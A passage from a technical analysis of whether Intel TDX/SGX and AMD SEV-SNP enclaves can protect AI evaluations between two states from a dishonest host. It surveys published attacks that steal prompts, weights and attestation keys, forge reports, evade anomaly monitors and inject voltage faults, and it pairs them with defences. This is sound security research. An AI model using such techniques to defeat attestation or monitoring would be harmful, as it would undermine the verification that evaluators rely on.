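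Intel built a countermeasure to single-stepping into TDX. When the TDX module detects signs of single-stepping, it lets the virtual machine run for a random number of instructions before the host regains control. According to Hornetz and colleagues, researchers evaded the detection by slowing the processor down, and Intel replaced its timing-based check with one that counts instructions. *TDXploit* (Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) then showed that an attacker could predict the random numbers by running another virtual machine on the same core. The attack's single-stepping was more than 99.99% accurate, better than on a system without the countermeasure. Intel has announced plans to fix this.

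The attack takes about 3.7 milliseconds per instruction. At that rate, a million instructions would take an hour, and a billion, which a core normally finishes in under a second, would take 43 days. A host could use the attack on a short operation that uses a key but not on a whole evaluation, and a time limit in the agreed software would expose the attack.

### Transient execution and the theft of attestation keys

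The attacks described so far depend on how the enclave's software uses memory. Transient-execution attacks can expose the data itself, even if the software is carefully written. To save time, a processor runs instructions before determining whether they are needed or permitted. If they are not, it discards their results, but running them may already have changed the cache. An attacker can make that change depend on a secret and then measure the change.

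Foreshadow, which researchers published in 2018, used this effect to read enclave data from the cache nearest the core. Its most serious result was the theft of SGX attestation keys from Intel's own enclaves. Decipher's *What IT Needs to Know About Foreshadow* quotes the researchers as explaining that SGX reports at that time did not reveal which machine had signed them, so one compromised machine could "erode trust in the entire SGX ecosystem". Two states could avoid part of this problem by accepting reports only from one registered machine. A key stolen elsewhere would then be useless, but the host could still try to steal the registered machine's key.

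Intel responded with new microcode, the updatable low-level code inside a processor, and later with changes to the hardware. Van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues report in *CacheOut and SGAxe* that the fixes stopped the leak from the caches, but that in 2019 researchers found leaks from other small stores inside the processor, called buffers. At first an attacker had to wait for useful data to pass through a buffer, but CacheOut, in 2020, let the attacker choose what to leak.

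SGAxe extended CacheOut to SGX and, according to the researchers' website, *CacheOut*, worked even with all of Intel's side-channel countermeasures switched on. The researchers extracted attestation keys and told The Hacker News (2020) that they could "pass fake enclaves as genuine". Intel released new microcode and withdrew trust from the old keys.

*ÆPIC Leak* (Borrello, Kogler and colleagues, 2022) showed that some Intel processors returned leftover data directly when privileged software read from a certain part of the interrupt controller, so the attacker did not need to measure anything. The attack requires administrator privileges, so it posed little threat to most computer owners, but an SGX host has those privileges. Borrello and colleagues extracted attestation keys within seconds, and the only short-term remedies they saw were to disable that interface or stop relying on SGX. Intel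 later issued patches. In 2023 Daniel Moghimi published Downfall, an attack that uses an instruction for gathering scattered values from memory to leak data across the boundaries between programs, virtual machines and enclaves. Intel again responded with microcode.

This record matters for TDX as well, because an SGX enclave signs its attestation reports.

TDX has also had its own speculation flaws. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes one in the TDX module that a malicious virtual machine could use to read the module's memory, potentially one bit at a time. A host can start such a virtual machine itself. *TELESCOPE* describes an attack from the other thread of a core that runs two threads at once. The attack recovered an RSA key with an average error of less than one bit, and read a virtual machine's memory at 52.6 bits per second, fast enough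 to read a 256-bit key in about five seconds if the host knows where the key is. Reading memory this way also requires suitable code fragments in the victim's software.

### TDXRay: rebuilding prompts from a confidential virtual machine

The most relevant test for an AI evaluation is TDXRay, which Hornetz and colleagues presented in May 2026. They identified four signals that a TDX host can observe:

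| Signal | How it works | Finest detail |
|---|---|---|
| SEPTrace | The host blocks pages and notes which one causes a fault | 4-kilobyte page |
| Load+Probe | The host tries to read private memory. It gets no data, but the attempt takes longer if the virtual machine has recently used that line, and longer still if it wrote to it | 64-byte line |
| TSX-Probe | The host makes the same attempt inside a transaction, a group of operations that succeeds or fails as a whole. The transaction fails if the line is in the core's nearest cache | 64-byte line |
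| MWAIT-Probe | The host puts a core to sleep until something touches a chosen line | 64-byte line |

They studied the signals on three generations of Xeon server processors (Sapphire Rapids, Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids). Their tool combines page faults with one of the cache signals. It waits until the virtual machine accesses a page of interest, lets the machine run briefly, and then checks which lines of that page are in the cache.

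The first target was a version of AES that uses lookup tables. The OpenSSL library disables this version by default because it leaks, but researchers use it as a benchmark. Each table has 256 entries in 16 cache lines, so an observed line reveals $\log_2 16 = 4$ of the 8 bits of the table index. In the first round of encryption, the index combines a byte of the input with a byte of the key, so a host that knows the input can work out half of that key byte. TSX-Probe succeeded every time with 100 encryptions per input value, in 89 milliseconds. MWAIT-Probe needed 5,000 encryptions and succeeded 97.7% of the time, but it causes no page faults and is harder to notice.

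The second target was a language model's tokeniser, the program that splits a prompt into words and word fragments and replaces each with a number. It looks up each fragment in a hash map, a large table divided into lists. A formula picks the list, and the tokeniser goes through it until it finds a match. Where it stops usually identifies the fragment. The tokeniser normally runs on the main processor even when the model runs on a GPU, so a secure GPU does not prevent the attack.

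The host must find the table in the virtual machine's memory before it can read anyone's prompts. Hornetz and colleagues did this by sending their own prompts and watching which pages were accessed. For Llama 3.2, whose vocabulary of 128,256 fragments was spread over 2,175 pages, this took about six hours and roughly 4,000 prompts. The results stay valid until the program restarts.

They then had the victim process 500 questions, once each, and used another language model to pick out the prompt from the recovered fragments:

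| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the original prompt | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Prompts recovered perfectly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Full credit card details recovered, in a separate test with invented customers | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| US Social Security number recovered, in the same test | 90.8% | 99.8% |

The prompt attack ran on a Granite Rapids processor, against small models in a single-core virtual machine. Hornetz and colleagues expect a host could steal the models' responses in a similar way, but they did not test this.

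A developer state that hosts an evaluation would have an advantage over these researchers because the model is its own and it knows the vocabulary. But the agreed software should accept tests only from the evaluator state, which would hinder the published attack because the host could not send thousands of prompts to find the table. The host might get around this by rehearsing on a copy of the software or, if the evaluation includes any public questions, by using those as known prompts.

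### Reading the tests with the weights in hand

*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for the attacker to send prompts. Its attack recovers both prompts and responses from a TDX virtual machine, but assumes that the attacker has the model's weights. This is a strong assumption for a cloud company attacking a customer with a secret model, but a developer state that hosts a test of its own model already has the weights.

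The attack exploits software that saves time by skipping the weights of inactive neurons. Neurons are the small units of calculation in each layer of a model, and in many models only some of them are active for a given word. One neuron's weights fill at least a page of memory, so page faults reveal which neurons were active. The host locates these pages by watching the virtual machine load the model from disk. It then runs its own copy of the model, tries the most likely next words first, and stops at one that would activate the same neurons.

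The attack could recover text by watching 100 neurons in the model's first layer. On five models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters, the recovered text scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original on which 1 is a perfect match. The attack slowed the model by only 3.7% to 7.2%.

The evaluator state can largely prevent this attack by requiring software that does not skip neurons, or by running the whole model on GPUs. Running only part of the model on GPUs may not be enough. When Jo and colleagues assumed that the busier half of the neurons ran on a GPU, where the host could not observe them, they could still recover the text perfectly for three of the five models, though the score for OPT-6.7b fell to 0.03.

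### Recovering weights through activation functions

Spielman and colleagues extracted neural network weights directly from an SGX enclave by exploiting the activation function, the formula that each neuron applies to its weighted inputs. Many activation functions use the exponential function, whose usual implementation takes different paths for different inputs. For inputs above about 88.72, the result is too large to store, so the exponential function stops early. By single-stepping the enclave, the host can count the instructions and tell which path the function took.

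For a neuron with one input $x$, an unknown weight $w$ and no other terms, the host varies $x$ until it finds the exact point where the path changes. At that point

$$w \cdot x = 88.72168$$

If the change comes at $x = 3.2164$, the weight is about 27.58. A real neuron has several inputs and a constant called the bias, so the host finds as many such points as there are unknowns and solves the equations together.

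Spielman and colleagues' main target was a network that predicts insurance costs from 11 inputs. They recovered all 1,200 weights and biases of its first layer. The layer sizes they give imply about 2,200 parameters in total, so they recovered a little over half of a very small network. About 20 search steps per parameter brought the average error below 1%. In a second network, which multiplies two numbers, they again recovered the first layer. For the next layer they obtained only partial data without plus or minus signs, and could not determine the weights.

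This attack is not yet a practical way to steal a large language model. At 20 runs per parameter, a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion runs, or more than 600 years at a thousand runs per second. The attacker must also be able to set the inputs to any number. An evaluator state can't do this by choosing the words of its tests, because the model converts each word into a fixed set of numbers. Recovering the weights of deeper layers remains an unsolved problem, and on a GPU the host would need some other way to count instructions. The attack does show that ordinary machine-learning software can leak weights because its programmers wrote it for speed.

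### How far the defences go

Microcode patches work well against a known processor flaw if the other side insists on them. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, published at sgx.fail, describes a case where this didn't happen. PowerDVD, a program for playing Blu-ray discs, accepted SGX machines without current updates because its makers could not expect every customer to install them, and researchers extracted attestation keys from such a machine. Two states with a few dedicated servers can be much stricter. But academic teams stole SGX attestation keys in 2018, 2020 and 2022, each time through a flaw that the existing patches did not cover. A state could look for such flaws too and would have good reason to keep them secret, so a fully patched machine may still have a flaw that only its host knows about.

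Patches also don't fix code that leaks through its memory accesses. In its *TDXRay* announcement of 2 April 2026, Intel names no patch and writes that software inside the enclave can mitigate the attack if developers follow its guidance. In the multiple-choice example, the program would read all four entries for every question and keep the one it needs, so the host would see the same pattern each time. Hornetz and colleagues tested a more efficient version for a tokeniser. Lookups became 52 to 369 times slower, but each still took only microseconds. Even at ten microseconds each, a million lookups would take ten seconds, which is a short delay to accept for keeping the tests secret.

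Protecting the tokeniser therefore adds little overhead, but someone has to check the rest of the software as well. Spielman and colleagues found that the safety of one common activation function depended on the settings of the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. In PyTorch, a machine-learning library, another function was safe only if the processor reported that it supported certain fast instructions. In an SGX enclave the host usually supplies that report, so it could falsely report that the instructions are missing and make the library use the leaky version. The two states should therefore examine the compiled program as well as its source code. Even perfect code gives no protection against a transient-execution flaw that exposes the data directly.

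The third defence is software inside the virtual machine that counts page faults and cache misses and compares them with a normal run. This should work better in an evaluation than in a commercial cloud, because the states can learn what is normal by rehearsing the same workload on the same type of machine. It would probably catch single-stepping and crude page-fault attacks. But Brasser and colleagues designed their cache attack to evade such monitors by running without interrupting the enclave, and a slowdown of 4%, like the smallest in *SparSEEty*, could pass for ordinary variation. Detection may also come too late, since TDXRay needs only one observation of a prompt. A monitor helps most if it is already running when the owners release their keys and can erase those keys at the first alarm.

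Hornetz and colleagues also propose hardware changes, such as a setting that prevents the host from blocking pages during a run. An evaluation that uses a fixed amount of memory could run without page blocking, but TDX currently has no way to turn it off.

### What a host could gain

Of the host's possible goals, stealing the tests is the one that experiments best show to be achievable, though the evaluator state can do much to prevent it by choosing the software carefully.

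An evaluator state that wants the weights would still do better to target the decryption key. Modern processors have AES instructions that use no lookup tables, so page and cache traces should reveal little about a key in well-written software. The host would probably need a new processor flaw like the one behind ÆPIC Leak, which exposed keys even from programs that used those instructions. The host could learn the model's architecture more easily. Spielman and colleagues cite earlier work that used a cache attack to find a network's number of layers and type of activation function.

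These attacks read data but do not change it, so a host could falsify a result with them only by stealing the attestation key or the enclave's signing key.

The attacks could also help a host abort runs with bad results. If the software executes different code depending on whether the model passes or fails, a page trace can reveal the outcome before the result leaves the enclave. Sending the result in a message of fixed length at a fixed time would not prevent this, so the software also has to make the same memory accesses in both cases.

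## Checking whether AMD's confidential virtual machines keep out their own host

AMD leaves more memory management to the host than Intel does in TDX. The hypervisor edits a virtual machine's page tables itself, and the hardware checks each access against a separate record of who owns the page. The most damaging software attacks on AMD's enclaves corrupt that record.

### How SEV became SEV-SNP

The original SEV encrypted each virtual machine's memory with a separate key. But whenever a virtual machine paused, the processor saved its registers to memory unencrypted, where the hypervisor could read or change them. SEV-ES, the next version, encrypted the registers as well.

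The host still decided which physical page each of the virtual machine's addresses mapped to. Asad and colleagues explain that it could swap in a different page, restore an old copy, map two addresses to the same page, or overwrite ciphertext so that it decrypted to garbage. Researchers demonstrated such attacks on both early versions. SEV-SNP added the ownership table, which AMD calls the Reverse Map Table, to stop them. It arrived with AMD's third-generation EPYC server processors, code-named Milan.

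Only the virtual machine can mark a page as accepted, and the hardware clears that mark whenever the hypervisor reassigns the page. If a virtual machine finds the mark missing from a page it had already accepted, it should stop, because the host has interfered.

The secure processor, a small processor on the same chip as the main cores, generates the memory keys and sets up this table. It starts before the main cores and runs firmware signed by AMD. It also measures the software and signs the attestation reports, so a host that can deceive it has few other defenses to overcome.

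### Reading repeated ciphertexts

The ownership table stops the hypervisor from writing to a virtual machine's pages, but not from reading the ciphertext in them. AMD's memory encryption is deterministic, so the host can tell when a block of memory returns to an earlier value.

Suppose the evaluation program copies the correct answer to each multiple-choice question into the same block of memory before marking that question. If the ciphertext is the same for questions 1 and 3, they have the same answer. A host that knows the answers to a few public questions can then work out which ciphertext stands for which letter.

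Careful programming protects less here than it does against the page and cache attacks on Intel's enclaves. A program can hide which table entry it needs by reading every entry each time, but it still has to store the needed entry somewhere, and this channel reveals stored values. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) lists an earlier attack, CipherLeaks, that broke cryptographic code written to leak nothing through its timing.

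The channel can also expose a model's weights. In HyperTheft, presented in 2024, Yuan and colleagues trained a network to turn a record of the ciphertexts from a running model into weights that behave much like the original's. Taking an inexact copy still amounts to theft, although their targets were far smaller than a frontier language model. The same group's CipherSteal, from 2025, recovered a model's input data, which in an evaluation would be the tests.

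AMD's encryption also depends on the address, which should prevent the host from comparing data stored in two places. *Heracles* (2025) showed that the host can still compare them. The hypervisor can have the hardware move an encrypted page, and the hardware re-encrypts it for the new address in the same way every time. A host that can get text of its choosing into the virtual machine can move pages until its guess and the secret have each been encrypted at the same address, then compare the ciphertexts.

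On current processors, AMD addresses this with ciphertext hiding, an option that stops other software from reading a virtual machine's ciphertext through the memory controller. A virtual machine can be set not to start without it, and the attestation report shows whether it is on. Two states should require this option.

Ciphertext hiding does not conceal which pages the virtual machine uses. *Lost in the Pages* (2025) describes how a host can recover programs in WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled code, by using page faults to pause an SEV-SNP machine. If an evaluator state loads a secret marking program after launch, the host could recover it this way. When other researchers released a toolkit for such measurements, AMD replied in its *SNPeek* bulletin that the techniques were already known.

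Newer chips can also hide the processor's event counters, which researchers had used to extract cryptographic secrets. But Asad and colleagues note that the attestation report does not directly cover this setting, so the other state would have to confirm it another way.

### Undoing writes and disturbing the run

A processor usually records a write in its cache first and copies it to memory later. *CacheWarp* (2024), an attack disclosed in November 2023, made the processor discard such a write before it reached memory, so the virtual machine read the older value. The ownership table did not detect this because the page still had the right owner and address. A host could use the attack to undo an update to the count of failed tests. The attack broke freshness using only software, and AMD had promised to prevent software attacks of this kind.

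In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) changed the stack pointer. A program uses this register to find its temporary data and the place to continue after a function finishes, so a wrong value can make it use the wrong data or run the wrong code. The attack works when two threads share a core. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers reconstructed a 2,048-bit RSA key, bypassed a password check and ran their own code in the virtual machine's kernel. A host that can do this can falsify a result without forging any attestation.

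The host can also send a virtual machine misleading interrupts, which are signals that make a processor stop and deal with an event. In *Heckler*, Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues (2024) injected interrupts whose handling changes a program's data. AMD's newest chips let the virtual machine list the interrupts it will accept.

Another attack in Shen and Qin's survey, by Takekoshi and colleagues, used the tables that describe the hardware to an operating system. The host supplies these tables, which can contain code that the kernel runs. The launch measurement leaves them out, so an accurate measurement would not reveal the intrusion. The two states could prevent this by building fixed tables into the agreed software and having it ignore the host's.

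### Corrupting the ownership table at start-up

The ownership table is in main memory, and some of its entries protect the rest of it. Those entries do not exist when the machine starts, so the secure processor has to write them while the host's software already controls the main cores.

In *RMPocalypse*, Schlüter and Shinde (2025) exploited this interval. A single eight-byte write at the right moment left the table under the host's influence, which let them switch on debugging in a protected virtual machine, fake its attestation, restore old memory and insert code. The attack's website, *RMPocalypse* (2025), lists every AMD generation that supports SEV-SNP as affected. SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* article gives the flaw a severity score of 6.0 out of 10. Such scores are lower for attacks that require administrator privileges, but the host already has those privileges, so an adviser shouldn't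 use the scores to rank the risks.

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, attacked the same table in a different way. An internal network on the chip carries data between the cores, the memory and the attached devices. The boot firmware, often called the BIOS, sets some of the network's routing rules. They found that the rules for devices override those for memory, so altered boot firmware could divert the secure processor's writes away from memory. The secure processor then treated the table as set up, although part of the table was still blank. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports a success rate of 100%.

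Researchers at ETH Zurich published two related attacks in 2026. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) causes the secure processor to write the attacker's values to devices inside the chip. *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) makes the secure processor's view of memory differ from that of the main cores, which lets the attacker read and write inside a virtual machine that has passed attestation.

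Researchers have not published a comparable series of attacks on TDX, but this is weak evidence that Intel's design is safer. The *FABRICKED* team also wanted to examine Intel's checks on its internal network, but gave up because the checks are proprietary and undocumented. AMD publishes more about its platform, which makes its mistakes easier to find.

### Mior: full access in 1,000 attempts out of 1,000

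Mior, which became public in November 2026, attacks the same start-up step through a different flaw. The attacker must control the hypervisor, the boot firmware and a plug-in device such as a graphics card (The Hacker News, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, 2026). A state that hosts an AI evaluation would control all three.

The attack diverts the secure processor's start-up writes to a graphics card's memory. The researchers chose a graphics card because they believe the secure processor reads the values back to check them, and the card can return them correctly. Start-up therefore finishes without an error. Part of the real table remains blank, including the entry that should protect the table itself, so the hypervisor can then rewrite the protections.

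They tested two uses of this:

- They switched on debugging in a virtual machine whose owner had forbidden it. The secure processor's own debugging commands then let them read and change the machine's memory.
- They copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one. The secure processor signed attestation reports that described the harmless software.

In an evaluation, the first attack would expose the weights, the tests and the key that signs the result. The host could wait to use it until both states had seen a report with debugging off and released their keys. The second attack would make both states send their keys directly to the host's software.

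The debugging attack worked in all 1,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the true failure rate on that machine is probably below about 0.3%. The corruption happens before anyone sends a secret, so a host whose attempt failed could restart the machine and try again without losing anything.

Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding enabled. That option stops the hypervisor from reading ciphertext, but in these tests the secure processor decrypts the data for the hypervisor.

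The researchers ran Mior on one processor, AMD's Zen 5 EPYC 9135. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but had no equipment to change the boot firmware on those chips. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the team's own summary, calls the attack software-only, which is accurate in the sense that nobody has to open the processor or touch the memory bus.

### Skyfall: reading registers through the cache

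Skyfall, published in the same week by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, is a transient-execution attack. To find data quickly, an AMD processor predicts the data's location in the cache from a short hash of the address, then checks the full address. According to the researchers' website, *SKYFALL*, an attacker can choose an address of its own that has the same hash as a protected address, and the processor briefly uses the protected data before the full address check detects the mismatch.

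AMD already had defences against an earlier group of such flaws, but the researchers found gaps in them. A hypervisor can deliberately make a virtual machine fail to start after the processor has loaded part of the machine's saved state into the cache. The processor then skips its usual cleanup. The researchers recovered register values and a disk-encryption key. They also read decrypted microcode, which could help an attacker look for further flaws.

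Skyfall gives the host much less than Mior. The published attack reads data but does not change it, and it reaches only a small part of the virtual machine's memory. To get the disk key, the researchers altered the victim's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. A host could not do that to software that both states had measured. The researchers say the host could instead single-step the virtual machine until the key appeared, but their test did not include this.

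On the other hand, Skyfall does not need altered boot firmware, and the key for the weights may be all the host wants.

### The stolen root seed

An attestation report helps the other state only if the firmware version in it is correct. In early SEV, each chip signed its reports with one fixed key. A host could install old firmware with a known flaw, steal the key and sign reports that falsely listed the newest version.

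AMD changed this in SEV-SNP. The chip has a secret root seed $s$ and computes a different value for each firmware version $v$, from 0 to 255. For one layer of firmware, the scheme in simplified form is

$$k_v = H^{\,255-v}(s)$$

where $H^{\,n}$ means applying a one-way hash function $n$ times. Firmware with version 10 receives $k_{10}$. It can hash that once more to get $k_9$, but it cannot reverse the hash to get $k_{11}$. The attestation key comes from this value, so outdated firmware cannot sign as if it were newer.

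The scheme fails if someone obtains $s$, because every $k_v$ can be computed from it. Shen and Qin extracted $s$ from a Milan processor, the EPYC 7413, using software alone. The first part of their attack used a flaw that AMD had mentioned in a 2021 bulletin. On Milan, AMD's signature covers the encrypted firmware but not the decrypted code, so an attacker who can tamper with the decryption key can change what the secure processor runs. AMD cannot remove the flaw because it is in permanent memory on the chip. AMD had instead raised the version number of later firmware, so that code run through the flaw would receive only the lowest-version key.

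The second part defeated that remedy. AMD stores the root seed in fuses, which it had protected against reading but not writing. Shen and Qin found two ways to exploit this. One makes the chip accept the attacker's firmware as version 255, and $k_{255}$ is the root seed itself. The other changes individual fuses and infers the seed from whether the resulting key changes.

With the seed, a host can forge a report for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet released. If the other state insists on the latest update, the host can forge a report that the update is installed. Both methods permanently alter fuses, so someone who examined the chip might find traces that would not appear in the reports.

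AMD replied in April 2026 that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. The attack does depend on that flaw, but AMD's fix for it relied on the root seed staying secret, and Shen and Qin showed that the seed does not stay secret.

Two states can avoid the published attack by refusing Milan processors. Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which blocks the first part of the attack. Shen and Qin did not determine whether newer chips protect their fuses against writing. If the fuses are unprotected, any new way to run code on the secure processor could expose the root seed again. In its May bulletins, AMD (2026) lists one such flaw, a missing lock that could let an administrator run code there, and provides firmware to fix it.

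### How much the patches are worth

AMD's record on software attacks is better than on physical ones such as memory aliasing, for which AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* announces no fix. It has issued or scheduled updates for most of the flaws above, including platform firmware for Mior due in December 2026. The other state can turn many of these remedies into conditions for releasing its keys:

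| Attack | What the host gains | What the other state can require |
|---|---|---|
| Reading ciphertexts | Stored secrets, including weights of small models | Ciphertext hiding |
| CacheWarp | Lost writes | Updated microcode |
| StackWarp | Control of the program, keys | Updated microcode, or one thread per core |
| RMPocalypse, Fabricked, Mior | Access to memory, forged reports | Firmware that fixes all three |
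| Skyfall | Registers and keys | Updated microcode and platform firmware |
| Root-seed extraction | Forged reports for any firmware version | No Milan processors |

The versioned keys help enforce these conditions. For StackWarp, AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the lowest microcode versions that a verifier should accept. A host with outdated firmware may be able to put a false measurement into a report, as Mior does, but it cannot sign with the updated version's key unless it has the root seed. The other state can therefore reject the forgery if AMD raised the version number with the fix.

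Fabricked and Mior need altered boot firmware, which a dishonest cloud employee might struggle to install but a state can install on its own machines. AMD's threat model treats boot firmware as untrusted, so these attacks break a promise that AMD made, unlike physical attacks, which the model excludes. The attestation report contains no warning of the altered firmware. *FABRICKED* reports that SEV-SNP switched on as usual when a server started with the researchers' own module in its boot firmware.

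AMD offers a lock that makes a processor accept only boot firmware signed by the server's manufacturer. Shen and Qin report that most motherboard makers leave it off, and that the flaw in Milan bypasses it. On newer chips, the two states could require this lock, which would make Fabricked and Mior harder to carry out. It would not stop RMPocalypse, *BREAKFAST* or *STALEUS*, because a hypervisor can carry those out without changing the boot firmware.

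Unpublished flaws are a bigger problem, as they are on Intel's processors. ETH Zurich reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025 and published it in April 2026. For much of that time, a host that knew of the flaw could have read everything in a fully updated machine while the machine's attestation reports still looked valid. Mior then turned out to work both before and after the fix for Fabricked. One university group found five ways to subvert the secure processor's work in little more than a year.

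## Checking for attacks by voltage, faults and opening the chip

Most of the attacks in the last two sections exploit mistakes in a processor's design, which the vendor can often patch. A host with physical access to the machine can also make a well-designed processor malfunction through fault injection, which means disturbing the chip so that it makes errors the attacker can use. The supply voltage is the easiest thing to disturb.

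### Why a processor miscalculates at low voltage

In each step of a processor's clock, signals pass through chains of transistors, and at the next tick the processor stores whatever has reached the end. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage. If the voltage is slightly too low, signals in the longest chains arrive late and the processor stores a wrong number without detecting the error. If the voltage is much too low, the processor crashes, so the attacker has to keep the voltage within the narrow range that causes errors without a crash.

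Manufacturers leave little voltage margin, because power consumption rises with the square of the voltage. The margin also varies with temperature and from chip to chip. In *Plundervolt* (2020), Murdock, Oswald and colleagues compared Intel processors of the same model and found that one stayed stable when they lowered its voltage by 0.25 volts, while two others crashed at a reduction of 0.16 volts. In their tests, lowering the voltage made multiplications fail but not additions, presumably because multiplication uses longer chains of logic gates.

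Memory encryption doesn't help against these errors, because they happen inside the processor before the result reaches memory.

### How one wrong signature reveals a key

RSA is a widely used method for signing and encrypting data. Its public key contains a number $n$, the product of two secret primes $p$ and $q$. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key, but ordinary factoring would take far too long for a real $n$ of 2,048 bits.

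To save time, most software computes a signature in two halves, one giving the remainder after division by $p$ and the other the remainder after division by $q$. It then combines them. Take $p = 5$, $q = 11$ and $n = 55$, with public exponent 3 and private exponent 27. To sign the number 2, the software computes $2^{27}$:

- Divided by 5, it leaves 3.
- Divided by 11, it leaves 7.
- The only number below 55 that leaves both remainders is 18, so the signature is 18. Anyone can check it, because $18^3 = 5832$, which leaves 2 when divided by 55.

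Now suppose a fault changes the first remainder from 3 to 4. The combined signature becomes 29, which is still right for 11 but wrong for 5. The difference between the two signatures is therefore a multiple of 11 and not of 5, and its greatest common divisor with $n$ is one of the secret primes:

$$\gcd(29 - 18,\ 55) = 11$$

The attacker can even do without the correct signature, if it knows what the software signed:

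$$\gcd(29^3 - 2,\ 55) = \gcd(24387,\ 55) = 11$$

A computer finds such a divisor almost instantly, even for numbers of 2,048 bits. The attacker doesn't need to control which wrong number comes out, as long as only one of the two halves is wrong.

The software can prevent this attack by checking each signature before releasing it. Here $29^3$ leaves a remainder of 24 instead of 2, so the software would discard the signature. Some cryptographic libraries run this check by default, and the two states should require it in the agreed software.

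### Plundervolt: lowering the voltage from software

Intel's Core processors had an undocumented setting that let privileged software change the voltage. Murdock and colleagues used it to lower the voltage briefly while an SGX enclave was running. All nine SGX processors they tested, from laptops and desktops, were vulnerable.

At first both halves of the RSA calculation went wrong, which made the result useless. The researchers then restored the voltage a third of the way through and recovered a 2,048-bit key from a single faulty result. Extracting an AES key took a couple of minutes. They also caused errors in elliptic-curve signatures, the kind that AMD's attestation keys produce, but did not recover a key from those signatures.

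Faults can also make a correct program misbehave. To find an entry in a list, a program may multiply the entry's position by the size of each entry. In one test, a fault made this product wrong, which caused an enclave to read and use a false entry that the attacker had put outside its protected memory. A host could in principle falsify a result this way, although the researchers had written the program for the test.

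Intel responded with a firmware update that disables the setting and a microcode update that includes the setting's status in attestation. The other state can therefore refuse a machine on which software can still lower the voltage.

### VoltPillager: restoring the attack with two wires

On these computers, a separate regulator chip on the circuit board supplies the processor's voltage. The processor sends requests to this chip over a small bus, and the chip cannot check who sent them. *VoltPillager* (Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2020) connected two wires to the bus and sent its own requests from a device that costs about $30 to build.

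The researchers caused a fault in 53 of 60 runs of a test on ordinary multiplications. They recovered an RSA key from an enclave on a computer with Intel's fix switched on. They also caused a fault in a sample file-encryption enclave from Microsoft in under 15 seconds, then computed the AES key from it in about two minutes. They used low-end Core processors and ruined one circuit board by accidentally short-circuiting the bus.

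Intel replied that "opening the case and tampering of internal hardware" was outside SGX's threat model, and took no further action.

In *PMFault*, Chen and Oswald (2023) carried out the attack on a server. Many server boards have a management controller, a small computer that lets staff operate the machine remotely. On a widely used Supermicro board, this controller could also command the voltage regulator. Chen and Oswald used software flaws to take over the controller and caused the same kind of errors inside an SGX enclave on a Xeon processor, again despite Intel's fix. They also destroyed the processor by raising the voltage to 2.84 volts, above the specified maximum of 1.52.

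Supermicro has said that its next generation of boards checks the controller's firmware and filters voltage commands. These measures protect an honest owner against intruders, but a state that hosts an evaluation can choose its own board. Chen and colleagues point out that a malicious provider could order boards with the attack circuit built in. SGX attestation does not cover the controller's firmware or the board's wiring.

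These attacks are harder to use on a real evaluation than on a test program. Setting the voltage slightly too low crashes the machine, which ends the run and gives the other state reason to ask what happened. The attack on Microsoft's sample also relied on an enclave that encrypted the same data as often as the host asked, which the agreed software doesn't need to do. None of the three experiments tested TDX.

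### Glitching AMD's secure processor

In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) avoided the problem of crashes by attacking before any virtual machine was running. They targeted AMD's secure processor, which holds the memory keys and signs attestation reports.

When the machine starts, the secure processor runs code from permanent memory on the chip. This code loads AMD's public key from a flash chip on the circuit board and compares the key's hash with a stored value. It then uses the key to check the rest of the firmware. The researchers put their own public key on the flash chip and briefly dropped the voltage during the comparison. If the timing was right, the secure processor accepted their key and ran firmware they had signed.

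The attack used a microcontroller that cost about $30 and a flash programmer that cost about $12. It worked on one server processor from each of the first three EPYC generations, Zen 1 to Zen 3. Each attempt took just over three seconds, and the device reset the machine after a failure. With the best settings, about one attempt in 775 succeeded on the Zen 3 chip. A success took 46.5 minutes on average on that chip and 13.5 minutes on the Zen 1 chip. Preparing the Zen 3 machine took under four hours.

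As with Mior, the host loses only time when an attempt fails. If the attempts were independent, a three-hour attack on the Zen 3 chip would succeed about 99% of the time. The successes in the experiment came at uneven intervals, so some attacks would take longer.

The researchers used their access in two ways:

- They extracted the secrets behind the attestation keys. By labelling their firmware as version 255, they obtained the Zen 3 chip's root seed, five years before Shen and Qin reached it with software alone.
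- On the Zen 2 machine, they installed firmware that decrypted a virtual machine's memory even though its owner had forbidden debugging. The measurement covers the virtual machine and not this firmware, so it would still have been correct.

The second method requires a new glitch each time the machine starts, so an observer might notice that start-up takes unusually long. Extracting the secrets requires only one successful glitch, after which the machine can run normally.

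AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement about them. Shen and Qin's 2026 survey of attacks on the secure processor mentions no voltage glitch on a Zen 4 or Zen 5 server chip. A successful glitch would probably get past the hash check that protects these chips from the software attack on Milan, because an attacker whose public key the chip accepts can sign firmware with any hash. The glitch is another reason to refuse Milan and older processors, but the two states have no published evidence that the newer ones resist it.

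### Electromagnetic pulses

A voltage drop affects a large part of the chip. An attacker can target a smaller area by holding a small coil above the chip and sending a strong pulse of current through the coil, which induces a brief voltage in the circuits underneath.

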